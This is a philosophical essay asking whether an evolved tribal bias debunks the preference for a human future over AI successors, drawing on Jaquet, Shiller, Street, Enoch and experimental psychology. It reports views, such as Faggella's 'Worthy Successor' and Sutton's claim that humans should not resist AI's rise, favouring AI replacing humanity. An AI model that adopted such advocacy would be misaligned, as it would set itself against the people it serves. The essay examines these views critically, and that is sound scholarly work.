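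Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes people who hold such views. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for treating AI as a mere tool, Faggella told him most people in the room disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel it would be fine if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

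Not all the guests called themselves successionists, and some hoped to enhance humans or merge them with machines. A gathering like this also doesn't show how common the view is in the industry. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people hold it but that they have great influence. He reported a feeling among them that ordinary people have caught a "reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour people over AI. This is a kind of debunking explanation, but it treats the preference as caught from other people rather than inherited.

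Faggella's own case is mostly about how good the successors could be. He told the symposium that people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", or could ask "cosmic questions" instead. He treats human genes as morally irrelevant here without explaining why anyone thinks otherwise. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he has defined a worthy successor as a being that would outdo all of humanity in ability, intelligence and power to survive, "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from ability. Many impartial people would reject that, since they don't think clever people's suffering matters more than anyone else's. In his interview series *The Trajectory*, Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future".

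Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through reward, appeals to progress. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. In another talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. Neither account includes a claim about evolved bias. Even if AI's rise were inevitable, that would not make it good. Matthew Barnett does blame a bias in favour of humans, but his charge does not depend on where the bias came from.

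The philosopher Derek Shiller comes nearer to the evolutionary argument. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, they should let humanity die out to make room for them. He wants this to happen without killing or force. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial progeny for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do as a species, but leaves open whether it would be an obligation.

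Shiller blames evolution for many human shortcomings, including arbitrary biases against other groups. In his conclusion, he warns that creatures attached to their own existence are prone to biases in favour of their sex, race or species, and asks readers to set these biases aside. These claims contain all the parts of a debunking argument, but he never combines them into one, and his case for replacement doesn't depend on them. A full evolutionary argument against preferring a human future therefore has to be reconstructed, mainly by combining Jaquet's account of tribalism with Hanson's diagnosis of attitudes to AI.

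The simpler complaint, that species is an arbitrary property, doesn't depend on evolutionary history. Jaquet makes this complaint about the treatment of animals in a separate paper, *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2020). He calls a property, such as eye colour, merely biological if we have it because we have bodies and it entails nothing about our minds. His premise is that beings who differ only in such properties deserve equal consideration for their equal interests. He supports it by pointing out that it explains why skin colour and sex don't affect how much someone's interests count.

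If that argument works, it provides a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think speciesism false. Unlike the evolutionary argument, it would still hold if tribalism turned out to have nothing to do with how people see animals or AIs. The evolutionary argument could at best undercut the belief in speciesism. Its one advantage is that it can still trouble someone who finds it obvious that being human matters. Such a person will reject Jaquet's premise about biological properties, but may be less comfortable on learning that this seems obvious to them because of a tendency that also produces racism.

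### Weighing interests and choosing who will exist

Both of Jaquet's arguments are about how to weigh interests, but people can compare a human future with an AI one without discounting anyone's interests. Neither future population exists yet and only one ever will, so if people go on having children, there will be no AI successors whose interests they have neglected.

A Welsh speaker may hope that people will still speak Welsh in a thousand years without thinking that an English speaker's toothache matters any less. Similarly, someone who wants a human future can accept that AIs resembling humans in every morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration, as Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They also argue that people would probably owe such AIs something extra for having created them. Someone might even take that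 as a reason not to create them.

The principle that like interests count equally therefore doesn't settle which future to prefer. It says how to treat the beings there are, or will be, and not which beings there should be. To conclude that nobody has a justified ground for ranking the human future higher, the critic needs a further premise:

*If the lives in two possible futures would go equally well, it makes no difference in itself who lives them.*

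Shiller offers the best argument for something like this. He starts from the judgement that it is wrong to go on warming the planet for our own gain when future generations would suffer much more than we benefit. A change of policy on that scale affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the warming would not have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Shiller argues that it must be wrong because it leads to a lower level of well-being than there could have been, whoever the people are. And if we have reason not to choose a lower level of well-being, we have a similar reason to choose a higher one. Under his Future Beneficence Principle, people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who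 those future beings are.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only harm to particular individuals can matter. But the principle is weaker than the premise the critic needs. It applies only when one future would be *much* better than another, so a person could accept it and still prefer humans when welfare would be equal. It also applies only when the loss to ourselves is comparatively small. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely or in despair, but someone who cares about humanity continuing would count its end as a great loss in itself. Shiller finds no weighty justification for that attachment, but the two sides disagree about whether it has one.

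Some people reject the critic's premise outright. In *Why I am not a successionist*, the writer would rather have "our actual descendants" spread across the planets, more slowly and with fewer total "utils" (units of welfare), than have a better AI replace them. A critic may answer that giving up welfare to keep the future human amounts to discounting AI welfare. The two can be impossible to tell apart in a single choice, but they lead to different choices as the amounts of welfare change.

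Suppose a human future would contain 95 units of welfare and an AI future 100. One person counts AI welfare at nine-tenths of its value, and so prefers the human future by 95 to 90. Another counts all welfare in full but thinks humanity's survival is worth an extra 10 units, and so prefers the human future by 105 to 100. If both futures were a hundred times larger, the first person would still prefer the human one, by 9,500 to 9,000, but the second would prefer the AI one, by 10,000 to 9,510. They would also differ if there were one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain, a human and an AI. The first person would give it to the human, while the second would have no reason to favour either patient.

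Jaquet's argument applies to the first person. To extend it to the second, a critic would have to show that tribalism can also make people who don't discount outsiders at all want their own group to survive. This is plausible, since experiments that Jaquet cites suggest that people care more about keeping their group ahead of another than about how much it gains, and a group that dies out has fallen behind. But it is an additional causal claim, and the evidence that people undervalue animals does not establish it.

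Humans in the distant future may not count as insiders. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and said that neither was "us". Tribalism would lead someone to favour those distant humans only if they already saw them as part of their group.

### Two alien species

Jaquet uses intelligent, peaceful aliens as a test for speciesism, and the same example shows how much changes when the outsiders do not exist yet. Suppose first that such a species lives on another planet. A disease is killing both aliens and humans, and doctors have enough medicine for half the patients. Someone who sends all of it to the humans because they are human gives less weight to the aliens' similar interests. They might say that the aliens matter just as much in themselves but that members of a species owe one another special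 consideration, a position Jaquet calls indexical speciesism. This is still partiality at the expense of beings who are ill and could recover, and the charge of tribalism clearly applies.

Suppose instead that no aliens exist. Biologists can settle an empty planet with either humans or an intelligent, peaceful species they have designed, and the lives would go equally well. They choose humans. It's hard to see whom they have treated unfairly. The intuition that it is wrong to neglect peaceful aliens doesn't apply, because there are no aliens to neglect. Jaquet's premise about biological properties doesn't apply either, since it too is about giving equal consideration to interests. So even if tribalism explains the biologists' choice and undermines their belief that the human planet is better, the intuitions that led Jaquet to call speciesism wrong don't show that the choice was wrong.

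A critic can make the second case harder by supposing that the aliens would never age, fall ill or be cruel to one another. Shiller's principle then favours the aliens, and many people would probably be somewhat inclined to agree. But they would be responding to how much better the aliens' lives would be, which is a reason to choose the aliens whether or not the preference for humans comes from tribalism.

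The second case can also turn into the first. Once the designed aliens are living on their planet, clearing it for humans would mean killing beings with interests of their own. Whether creating one being can ever make up for killing another is a separate dispute, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan examines in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* (2025). Singer thought it could for animals that are not self-conscious, but not for persons. If he was right about persons, creating humans could not make up for killing the aliens, and creating AI successors could not make up for killing humans. Conscious AIs may exist in large numbers before anyone has decided who should inherit the Earth. A preference for a human future that discounts nobody today would then affect existing beings with interests of their own.

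Reversing the roles is a better test of whether a person's preference is tribal. Suppose the aliens in the first case recover from the disease but later choose to stop having children and leave their planet to human settlers, whose lives go just as well. Someone who thinks that something is lost here too seems to value the continuation of any people with a history of its own, which loyalty to humans cannot explain. If they mind only when humans disappear, they have more reason to suspect tribalism.

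## Did evolution give us a preference for human survival?

The causal premise is that people prefer a human future because of an evolved group bias. This is a claim about history and psychology, so evidence from biology and experiments can support or weaken it. Most of the evidence is about groups of people or animals, so applying it to the desire for humanity to continue requires some care.

### Selection does not act for the good of the species

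A gene spreads when its carriers leave more descendants than other members of their species, and this can happen even if the species as a whole would be better off without the gene. So although people sometimes say that animals do things "for the survival of the species", natural selection doesn't work that way. If it did, we would expect it to produce an attachment to human survival.

The ratio of males to females is an example. If one male can father the young of nine females, the species would grow fastest with ten males for every ninety females. But every offspring has one father and one mother, so in such a population the average male would have nine times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who produced sons would have more grandchildren, and genes for producing sons would spread until the sexes were about equal. The biologist Ronald Fisher gave this explanation in 1930.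 Many species do have roughly equal numbers of each sex, even though many of the males never breed and still eat food that mothers could have used.

Selection can also act between groups. For example, a hill group and a river group might each have 100 people, with 80 altruists on the hill and 20 by the river. Without any altruism, everyone would have one child. Each altruist's help gives every member of the group an extra 0.01 children on average, but altruists have 0.2 fewer children than they otherwise would. On the hill, altruists then have 1.6 children each and the others have 1.8. By the river, altruists have 1.0 and the others have 1.2. If children take after their parents, the altruists' share falls from 80% to 78% on the hill and from 20% to 17% by the river. But the hill group grows so much faster that altruists rise from 50% to 53% of the two groups combined. This advantage lasts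 only if groups keep mixing, splitting or replacing one another, because the altruists' share keeps falling within each group.

The same process could hardly produce loyalty to a species because, as Singer pointed out, species replace one another too slowly and too rarely. Our ancestors had only a handful of rival species but a vast number of rival bands. They did live alongside Neanderthals, who died out, but they also had children with them, and anyone who fought Neanderthals was probably fighting for a band.

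Our ancestors also had no idea that humanity could end. Coleman and colleagues point out that many religious traditions describe temporary catastrophes, and that it was only in the Enlightenment that thinkers began to consider that the species might disappear for good. People can have an evolved feeling, such as sexual desire, without understanding what it is for. But at most, evolution could have given us a feeling that we began to apply to humanity's survival once somebody had thought of it.

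### Loyal to the tribe, hostile to other humans

The best candidate for that feeling is parochial altruism, a readiness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. Both traits are puzzling, because helping the group disadvantages the helper and hostility to outsiders means giving up the benefits of trading with them.

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a solution in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). They simulated many generations of small groups, under conditions meant to resemble those of our ancestors towards the end of the last ice age. Each individual was either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists helped their group at some disadvantage to themselves, and tolerant individuals gained from peaceful dealings with other groups. Groups sometimes went to war, and only parochial altruists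 fought. The side with more fighters usually won, and its descendants replaced the losers.

In the simulations, altruism and parochialism could spread together because groups with many parochial altruists won wars, but neither trait could spread alone. Tolerant altruists made sacrifices for benefits that selfish neighbours enjoyed without contributing, while parochial but selfish individuals lost the gains from trade and would not fight. The simulated populations tended to settle either into peace, with mostly tolerant and selfish members, or into frequent war, with mostly parochial altruists. Jaquet cites models of this kind as part of his evidence that tribalism evolved.

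A simulation can show that something could have evolved, but not that it did, and archaeologists disagree about how common prehistoric war was. But suppose Choi and Bowles are right. The outsiders in their model are other humans, so a warrior who spared enemies because they were fellow humans would have fought less effectively, and a group full of such warriors would have lost. The theory therefore predicts that people will risk their lives for their tribe and care little about the rest of the species. On its own, it gives no reason to expect anyone to want all of humanity to continue.

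### How tribal loyalty could stretch to humanity

If tribalism does explain a preference for humanity, the preference must be a by-product or cultural extension of a tendency that evolved for other reasons.

The by-product explanation is plausible if the tendency is flexible about what counts as a group. In *Can Race Be Erased?* (2001), Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides showed people an argument between members of two racially mixed teams, then asked who had said what. People who sort speakers by race tend to confuse speakers of the same race. When the speakers' shirts showed which team they belonged to, people sorted them by race much less. This change took less than four minutes. People seem to keep track of who is allied with whom, and to use race when it is the best clue they have.

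A mind like that could easily treat humans as a team when someone describes AI systems as rivals. But it could also put humans and AIs on the same team. A soldier whose unit relies on an AI might feel closer to the AI than to the human enemy. The by-product explanation therefore predicts that people's preference for humans will depend a good deal on how someone describes the situation. The preference should be weaker when humans and AIs never compete, as in the two futures a thousand years away.

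On the cultural explanation, people learned to think of all humans as "us" from universal religions, declarations of human rights and school. Tribalism might still explain the warmth of the feeling, but it would not explain why people feel it for humanity instead of for their nation. People often widened their loyalties in this way because they came to see the boundaries between tribes as arbitrary. Their attachment to humanity would then come partly from impartial reasoning, which the critic wants to rely on.

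The group that people have in mind may not even be biological. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, discusses two cases invented by the philosopher Travis Timmerman. Anomaly is born to human parents and looks like any other baby, but a mutation has changed her DNA so much that she could never have children with a human, and her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. Irene is a human with equally limited mental capacities, and a scientist gives her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog without changing her DNA. Anomaly isn't human if species are defined by genes, and Irene isn't if they are defined by bodily form. Jaquet expects that most people who put humans first would insist that both are human and reject the definitions. His guess seems good, though it isn't a survey result. If he is right, being "one of us" depends partly on things like having human parents,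 and a critic cannot assume that evolution gave us a fixed category of human that excludes every possible AI.

### Random groups and French names

A classic experiment by Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel in 1973 suggests that people will favour almost any group they are put in. As Jaquet recounts it, they divided participants into two groups and told them that the division was random. Each participant then allocated money to the others anonymously. Participants favoured their own group, and they cared more about staying ahead of the other group than about how much their own group received. Someone with this attitude would rather give £8 to an insider and £3 to an outsider than £10 to each.

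The experiment supports the by-product explanation, because people who will favour a group that means nothing could surely favour humans over AIs. It is weaker evidence about survival. The stakes were tiny, and the participants were sharing money among people who were there to receive it. It would be surprising if any of them had wanted their random group to continue after the experiment. People can evidently favour a group without caring whether it continues, so they could be biased towards humans without wanting humanity to last.

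Jaquet also cites six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues (2006) as evidence that people treat animals as an outgroup. In one, British participants received a sheet of typically English names, such as Edward and Mary, and a sheet of French names, such as Armand and Yvette. Beside the names was a mixed list of words associated with humans, such as "person" and "citizen", and with animals, such as "pet" and "wild". Participants drew a line from each name to the word they thought suited it best. They connected French names with animal words more often than they did English names.

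This shows that people think of foreigners as slightly more like animals. It is weaker evidence that they think of animals as foreigners, which is what Jaquet needs. Someone who already ranked animals below humans, for whatever reason, might insult a rival group by comparing it to animals. The same problem would arise with AI. If British people connected French names with words like "circuit" and "program", we would learn something about their view of the French, but not that tribalism had formed their view of machines.

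### Do adults learn to put humans first?

In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola describes research with Jim Everett and Nadira Faber that tested the connection between speciesism and prejudice more directly. They developed a questionnaire, the Speciesism Scale, to measure how speciesist people are. People with higher scores also tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic, and to have less empathy. Scores were unrelated to age or education. The scale also predicted behaviour. For example, high scorers were more willing to spend time helping homeless people than helping to secure basic rights for chimpanzees.

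The researchers also asked people whether they would rather help a chimpanzee or a human with a severe mental disability. Most were much more willing to help the human, even if they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. Beliefs about intelligence and suffering explained only a small part of their choices. This finding helps the critic most because it suggests that some people would still favour humans over AIs even if they were convinced the AIs' minds were just as rich.

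The correlations with prejudice help less. They may explain why some people are more speciesist than others, but not why people with no racist or sexist views also tend to favour humans. The correlations also may not carry over to AI. Caviola and colleagues found that speciesism goes together with social dominance orientation, the belief that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. Animals are weaker than we are, but AI successors might be much stronger, and someone with this belief has no obvious reason to object to them, except that humans would lose their place at the top.

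If tribalism makes people put humans first, one would expect children to do so too. Jaquet argues that tribalism is innate partly because it appears so early. Infants prefer people who speak their native language, and three-year-olds in the United States and Taiwan preferred faces of their own race. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues tested whether children put humans first in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021). In two studies with 622 participants in total, they asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when humans and either dogs or pigs were in danger, and varied the number on each side. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs, but children often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Children cared less about pigs, but most still saved ten pigs over one person.

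Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn from others that humans matter far more than animals. Affection for pets may explain some of the children's answers about dogs, but it hardly explains their answers about pigs. An evolved trait can also appear late, as adult teeth do. Still, these children were well past the age at which tribal preferences appear, and they knew which characters were human, so early tribalism does not seem to be enough to make people put humans first.

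Nobody in these studies had to choose between a human future and an AI one. But if adults learned to rank humans far above pigs, they may also have learned to rank humans above machines, and the critic would have to explain how they learned this.

### The rival explanation from eating meat

Jaquet's other explanation of speciesism is that it helps people excuse eating meat, which offers one answer, at least for our preference for humans over animals. In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* (2019), he traces speciesism to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Psychologists call the conflict between eating meat and caring about animals the meat paradox. In earlier experiments, people credited animals with fewer mental abilities after eating beef than after eating nuts, and when they expected to eat meat than when they expected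 fruit.

Jaquet and Florian Cova ran three online experiments to test whether dissonance also makes people more speciesist. Participants first reported how often they ate meat. In one experiment, half then read an argument that eating meat is wrong because it harms animals unnecessarily, and the other half read that vegetarian diets are healthy. Everyone rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with nine statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals". In all three experiments, meat-eaters who had been reminded of the harm to animals gave more speciesist answers than those who hadn't.

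The reminder increased speciesism, but the meat-eaters in the comparison groups were speciesist as well. Jaquet replies that they were probably experiencing dissonance too, since they also ate meat. As evidence, he notes that people who ate meat more often were more speciesist. The correlation was 0.17 among roughly 1,500 meat-eaters, so how often they ate meat accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their speciesism. The 81 vegetarians in the studies, on average, somewhat disagreed with the speciesist statements.

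Perhaps people eat less meat because they are less speciesist, instead of the other way round. Jaquet answers with an experiment in which researchers told people how intelligent pigs and tapirs were. The information changed people's views of the moral standing of tapirs, which they don't eat, but not of pigs. This makes it hard to believe that people form their opinions of animals first and then decide which ones to eat. But it doesn't show that dissonance is the main cause of speciesism, and a correlation of 0.17 suggests that much else is involved.

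Hopster makes this criticism, saying that the meat paradox may well be one of the causes but its weight is hard to estimate. In this paper, Jaquet's definition of speciesism covers anyone who thinks humans differ from other animals in some way that matters morally. Hopster objects to this definition too. Even Singer believes there is such a difference, since he thinks death is usually a greater loss for a being that is aware of its own existence over time. Some of the questionnaire's statements have a similar problem. Someone could agree that human interests should always come first because they think humans usually have more at stake, without discounting an animal's interest when it is the same as a human's.

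Hopster thinks such cases may be common. A human parent who loses a child suffers grief and perhaps regret, while a green sea turtle never looks after its young. It is hard to say what it would mean to give their suffering equal weight. Similarly, someone may prefer a human future because they expect AI lives to be unlike human lives, even if an experimenter tells them the two contain equal welfare.

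The more speciesism results from excusing what we do to animals, the less we can infer from it about our attitude to AI. Vegetarians are a particular problem for a critic who relies on tribalism, because they mostly rejected speciesism even though they are presumably as tribal as anyone else. But some of them may have become vegetarians because they were already unusually impartial. It would be useful to know whether vegetarians also prefer a human future to an AI one. If they do, eating meat can't be the reason, and tribalism would seem to explain that preference better than it explains speciesism.

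### Do people mind the end of the species?

If evolution gave people a special attachment to the survival of their species, human extinction should stand out to them more than the extinction of zebras. Schubert and colleagues found the opposite. Among British participants, 23% judged the step from 80% dead to extinction to be greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead when the victims were humans, compared with 44% when they were zebras. In the American sample, the figures were 19% and 35%.

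This doesn't mean people would rather save zebras. Schubert and colleagues think that participants felt so strongly for the human victims that the first 80% of deaths dominated their judgement. That may well be a bias in favour of humans, but it favours the individuals who would die rather than the species.

Participants focused more on the species when they had a reason to. Reminding the British sample that humanity could have a long future raised the share who singled out extinction from 23% to 50%, and describing that future as free of war, crime and depression raised it to 77%. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to single out extinction, as were people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause. The researchers found many of the latter group through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much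 good as possible. In that small group, 24 of 28 people singled out extinction without any reminder.

The participants' concern for the species grew with reflection and with information about how well future people would live, and those most concerned included people who try to be impartial. A debunker would expect the opposite. Singer, for example, treats a quick emotional reaction that weakens on reflection as a sign of an evolved bias. Impartial concern for the welfare of future generations explains these results better than tribalism does. But that concern gives no reason to oppose AI successors whose lives would go just as well, and the participants did not have to consider any successors.

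The attachment also seems fairly weak. In one study by Coleman and colleagues, 251 Americans ranked eight problems by their importance to society. Reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. In the same study, 27% thought extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad, and 7% thought it would be good. The low ranking may partly reflect how unlikely people think extinction is. Even so, it is hard to imagine parents being this relaxed about their children's survival, a concern that evolution strongly favoured.

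Hopster warns that surveys about speciesism often capture first reactions, and that participants who have never thought about the relevant principles may form a view while answering. The same is true of surveys about human survival. A few sentences can raise a figure from 23% to 77%, so many participants probably had no settled opinion for evolution to explain.

### Experiments on attitudes to AI

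The interviews by De Freitas and colleagues about humanlike robots come closest to testing the preference directly, but the answers are hard to interpret because participants doubted whether the robots were conscious.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate some of the possible reasons. They gave 2,702 people short descriptions of an AI, varying whether it was autonomous (able to govern itself) and whether it was sentient. Describing it as sentient did more to increase people's moral concern for it, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening.

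The AI is an outsider in all of these descriptions, so group membership can't explain why people reacted differently to different descriptions. People respond to what they think an AI can feel and what it might do. Some bias could remain after accounting for both, but the experiments weren't designed to measure it. Successors that ran their own civilisation would be sentient and autonomous, so people might feel both more concern for them and more fear of them.

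Research on animals suggests a better test. *Speciesism in AI* (2025), which compares language models' answers with people's, uses dilemmas in which a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same illness and there is medicine for only one. Some versions describe the two as having equal mental capacities. Researchers could replace the chimpanzee with a conscious AI that needs repair. That would measure how people weigh interests, but to study the preference for human survival, researchers would have to ask people to compare whole futures with equal welfare. They could remind half the participants of rivalry between humans and AIs, which should strengthen the preference if it is tribal. They could also ask about a distant planet where one alien species might gradually give way to another. If people were just as keen for the original aliens to continue, loyalty to humans could not be the explanation.

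### Evolution or culture?

Even a clear link between the preference and group bias would not show that evolution was responsible. Philosophers who use debunking arguments often leave the biology vague. Kahane has said that it doesn't matter whether any particular evolutionary explanation is true, as long as some such explanation probably is. That may be enough for an argument against all moral beliefs, but an argument against just one needs an explanation that covers that belief.

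In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy examine the biology behind two global arguments. One is by the philosopher Richard Joyce, who thinks evolution gave humans a special capacity for moral judgement because people who see cooperation as a duty are better at resisting short-term temptations. Levy and Levy reply that storing food for the winter also requires resisting temptation, so the same reasoning would predict a special capacity for prudence. They add that brain-imaging studies have found no area that is active in all moral judgements and only in those.

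In the other argument, Street claims that evolution strongly influenced *what* people value. Levy and Levy say that most scientists who study the question attribute people's values mainly to culture. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed enormously within a few centuries or even decades, which is far too fast for natural selection. Moral rules also vary widely between societies. Nearly all societies have some rule against harming others, but some allow harm only to outsiders, while others allow harm to certain members of their own group.

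They also point out that evolutionary models of altruism explain behaviour, not beliefs. A worker ant can be an altruist in the biologist's sense without believing anything, and the individuals in Choi and Bowles's simulation fight for their groups without any belief about whether their groups deserve to win. A debunker must also explain how the behaviour led to a moral belief.

Finally, Levy and Levy accuse Street of choosing convenient examples. It is easy to see how believing that one should help one's family could have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but much harder to see the advantage in the widespread beliefs that racism is deplorable and that we should protect the interests of future generations. Street answers that evolution gave people basic tendencies, and that culture and reflection can lead them far from those tendencies.

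These objections only slightly weaken the claim that tribalism evolved. Jaquet's evidence for that claim is better than Street's evidence for particular moral beliefs, because people everywhere favour insiders and begin to do so in infancy. The objections are much stronger against the inference from favouring one's own group to favouring humanity as a whole. Levy and Levy give concern for distant future generations as an example of a belief that evolution doesn't readily explain, and the idea that humanity might end is only a few centuries old. If people are attached to the survival of the species, that attachment probably comes mostly from culture.

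A critic could accept this and say that people prefer a human future because their culture taught them to regard all humans, and only humans, as "us". This causal premise is more plausible, but it makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. Natural selection may not favour true moral beliefs, but Levy and Levy point out that cultural learning also gave us science and mathematics, and may favour beliefs that are consistent and well supported. The critic would have to show that people learned this particular loyalty for reasons unrelated to whether it was justified.

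## Does an evolved origin make a value unjustified?

Suppose the causal premise is true, and people prefer a human future because evolution made them loyal to their own group. A critic still has to defend the epistemic premise that this loyalty is a poor guide to which future is better.

The epistemic premise implies that the preference for a human future was equally likely, or nearly so, to become popular whether or not that future is better. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it is better, then learns that nearly everyone prefers it. If the preference had a 95% chance of becoming this popular either way, its popularity is no evidence and she should stay at 50%. But if careful thought tends to weed out mistaken preferences, a mistaken one might have had only a 60% chance of becoming this popular, compared with 95% for a correct one. Her confidence should then rise to 0.95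 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%.

### Street's dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer started from the global debunking argument in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good, or are reasons for action, whatever anyone's attitudes are or would be on reflection. A realist thinks genocide would still be wrong if everybody came to approve of it.

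Street's first premise is that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what people value. She lists six judgements that people make in very different cultures. The first is that if something would promote one's survival, that is a reason in favour of it. Others are that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people should treat well those who have treated them well. We can imagine creatures with the opposite values, who seek out predators and attack their own young, but they would soon die out.

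Sharon Street doesn't think that anyone inherits value judgements fully formed. Natural selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and our judgements grew out of these. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's babies, and people's considered moral views would probably be different too.

The first judgement on Street's list is about one's own survival, and the list doesn't mention humanity's survival. But Street also thinks selection explains why people regard killing a human as much more serious than killing an animal, a judgement closer to the preference for a human future.

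Realists have to decide whether selection had any connection with the moral truth. If it had none, it acted on our values as wind and tides act on a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might drift there, but only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. A realist can object that people have thought hard about their values for centuries, and that this reflection can correct the errors. Street answers that people can only assess some values by relying on others. If selection distorted all the values they started with, then the values they use to assess the rest are distorted too.

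The other option is to say that selection favoured true beliefs about value, as it presumably favoured true beliefs about fires and predators. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with the rival hypothesis that value judgements helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt they should look after their children did so, and left more descendants.

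Street's explanation works whether or not parents really should look after their children. It is simpler than the realist's, because it doesn't require independent moral facts, and clearer, because it is hard to see how noticing such facts would help an animal when, unlike obstacles and predators, they can't physically harm it. It also covers more cases. People have a deep tendency to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than insiders, and a realist can hardly say that they evolved to think so because it is true.

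Anyone who believes it is an objective truth that the human future is better faces the same choice about that belief. The second option, that evolution favored ancestors who grasped the truth, looks even less plausible here than usual, because our ancestors never met an AI successor and so couldn't have gained anything by grasping the truth about one. If the belief is true, then, people must have reached it by luck or by reflection. A critic who wants to debunk only this belief can't dismiss reflection as Street does, because the critic relies on it too. Defenders can therefore reply that people have thought about the end of humanity and found good reasons to regret it, and the critic would have to discuss those reasons.

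### If survival is good

David Enoch, a realist, tries to escape the dilemma. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he accepts that if our beliefs about what we should do match the independent truths, realists must explain why. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, this is difficult because we usually explain a correlation between two sets of facts by saying that one causes or constitutes the other, and Enoch's kind of realist can say neither about moral facts and moral beliefs. But a third factor might account for both. For example, two clocks can agree because the same person set them, even though neither affects the other.

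Enoch's third factor is survival. He assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures whose value judgements lead them to do things that help them survive. If survival is good, many of those judgements will be true, such as the judgement that one should feed a hungry child. Selection would then steer creatures towards true beliefs about value, even though it responds only to survival and reproduction.

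The usual objection is that Enoch assumes what he needs to prove. Jaquet makes it briefly, noting that the belief that survival is good is one of the most promising targets for an evolutionary debunking argument. The philosopher Katia Vavova develops it with a comparison in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova, 2014). Suppose an optometrist tells you that you seem to be blue-green colour-blind. You can't answer by pointing at a wall and saying you can see it is green. You would need an independent check, such as labelled colour cards.

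Vavova finds the same fault in two other defences of realism. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that we should count ourselves lucky that our evolved beliefs are true, which is like a colour-blind person saying he was lucky to get this colour right. Parfit suggested that some moral beliefs are credible in themselves, and that this helps to justify them, which is like the colour-blind person saying that sometimes he can just tell.

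However, a demand for independent support can be too strict. Street thinks we can't rationally keep a belief unless we have a good reason to think it true, and that reason can't rely on the beliefs in question. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, applies this rule to the senses. You can check your eyes against your ears, but you can't check all your senses at once without using any of them. If you set aside everything you have learned through them, you lose all of science, including the theory of evolution. Enoch can therefore say that anyone defending a basic way of forming beliefs must assume, as he does, that some of its results are correct.

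This answer works against a sceptic who only says we might be wrong. The optometrist is harder to answer because she has test results. A debunker needs similar evidence, and Vavova thinks the best version of the argument includes the premise that the moral beliefs which help people reproduce differ from the true ones. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that without some idea of which moral beliefs are true. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova turns this problem into a dilemma for debunkers. If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, we have no reason to think ours are mistaken, and if we may rely on some, we can use them to correct the rest.

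*Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) defends realism by considering two cases. If a certain normative claim is true, realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma, and if it is false, they can accept the other, so evolution gives them no new reason to worry. Applied to survival, the argument would be that if survival is good, evolution led us to the truth, and if it isn't, we are badly mistaken and ought to be sceptical. This may reassure a realist, but it leaves open whether survival is good.

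Enoch's assumption that survival is somewhat good seems fair in a defence of morality as a whole, where the alternative is to reject every moral belief. It does little to support the preference for a human future over an AI one, because equal numbers survive in the two futures a thousand years away. A defender of that preference could instead assume that human survival is better than AI survival, but that is the judgement in dispute, and people can hold moral beliefs without assuming it.

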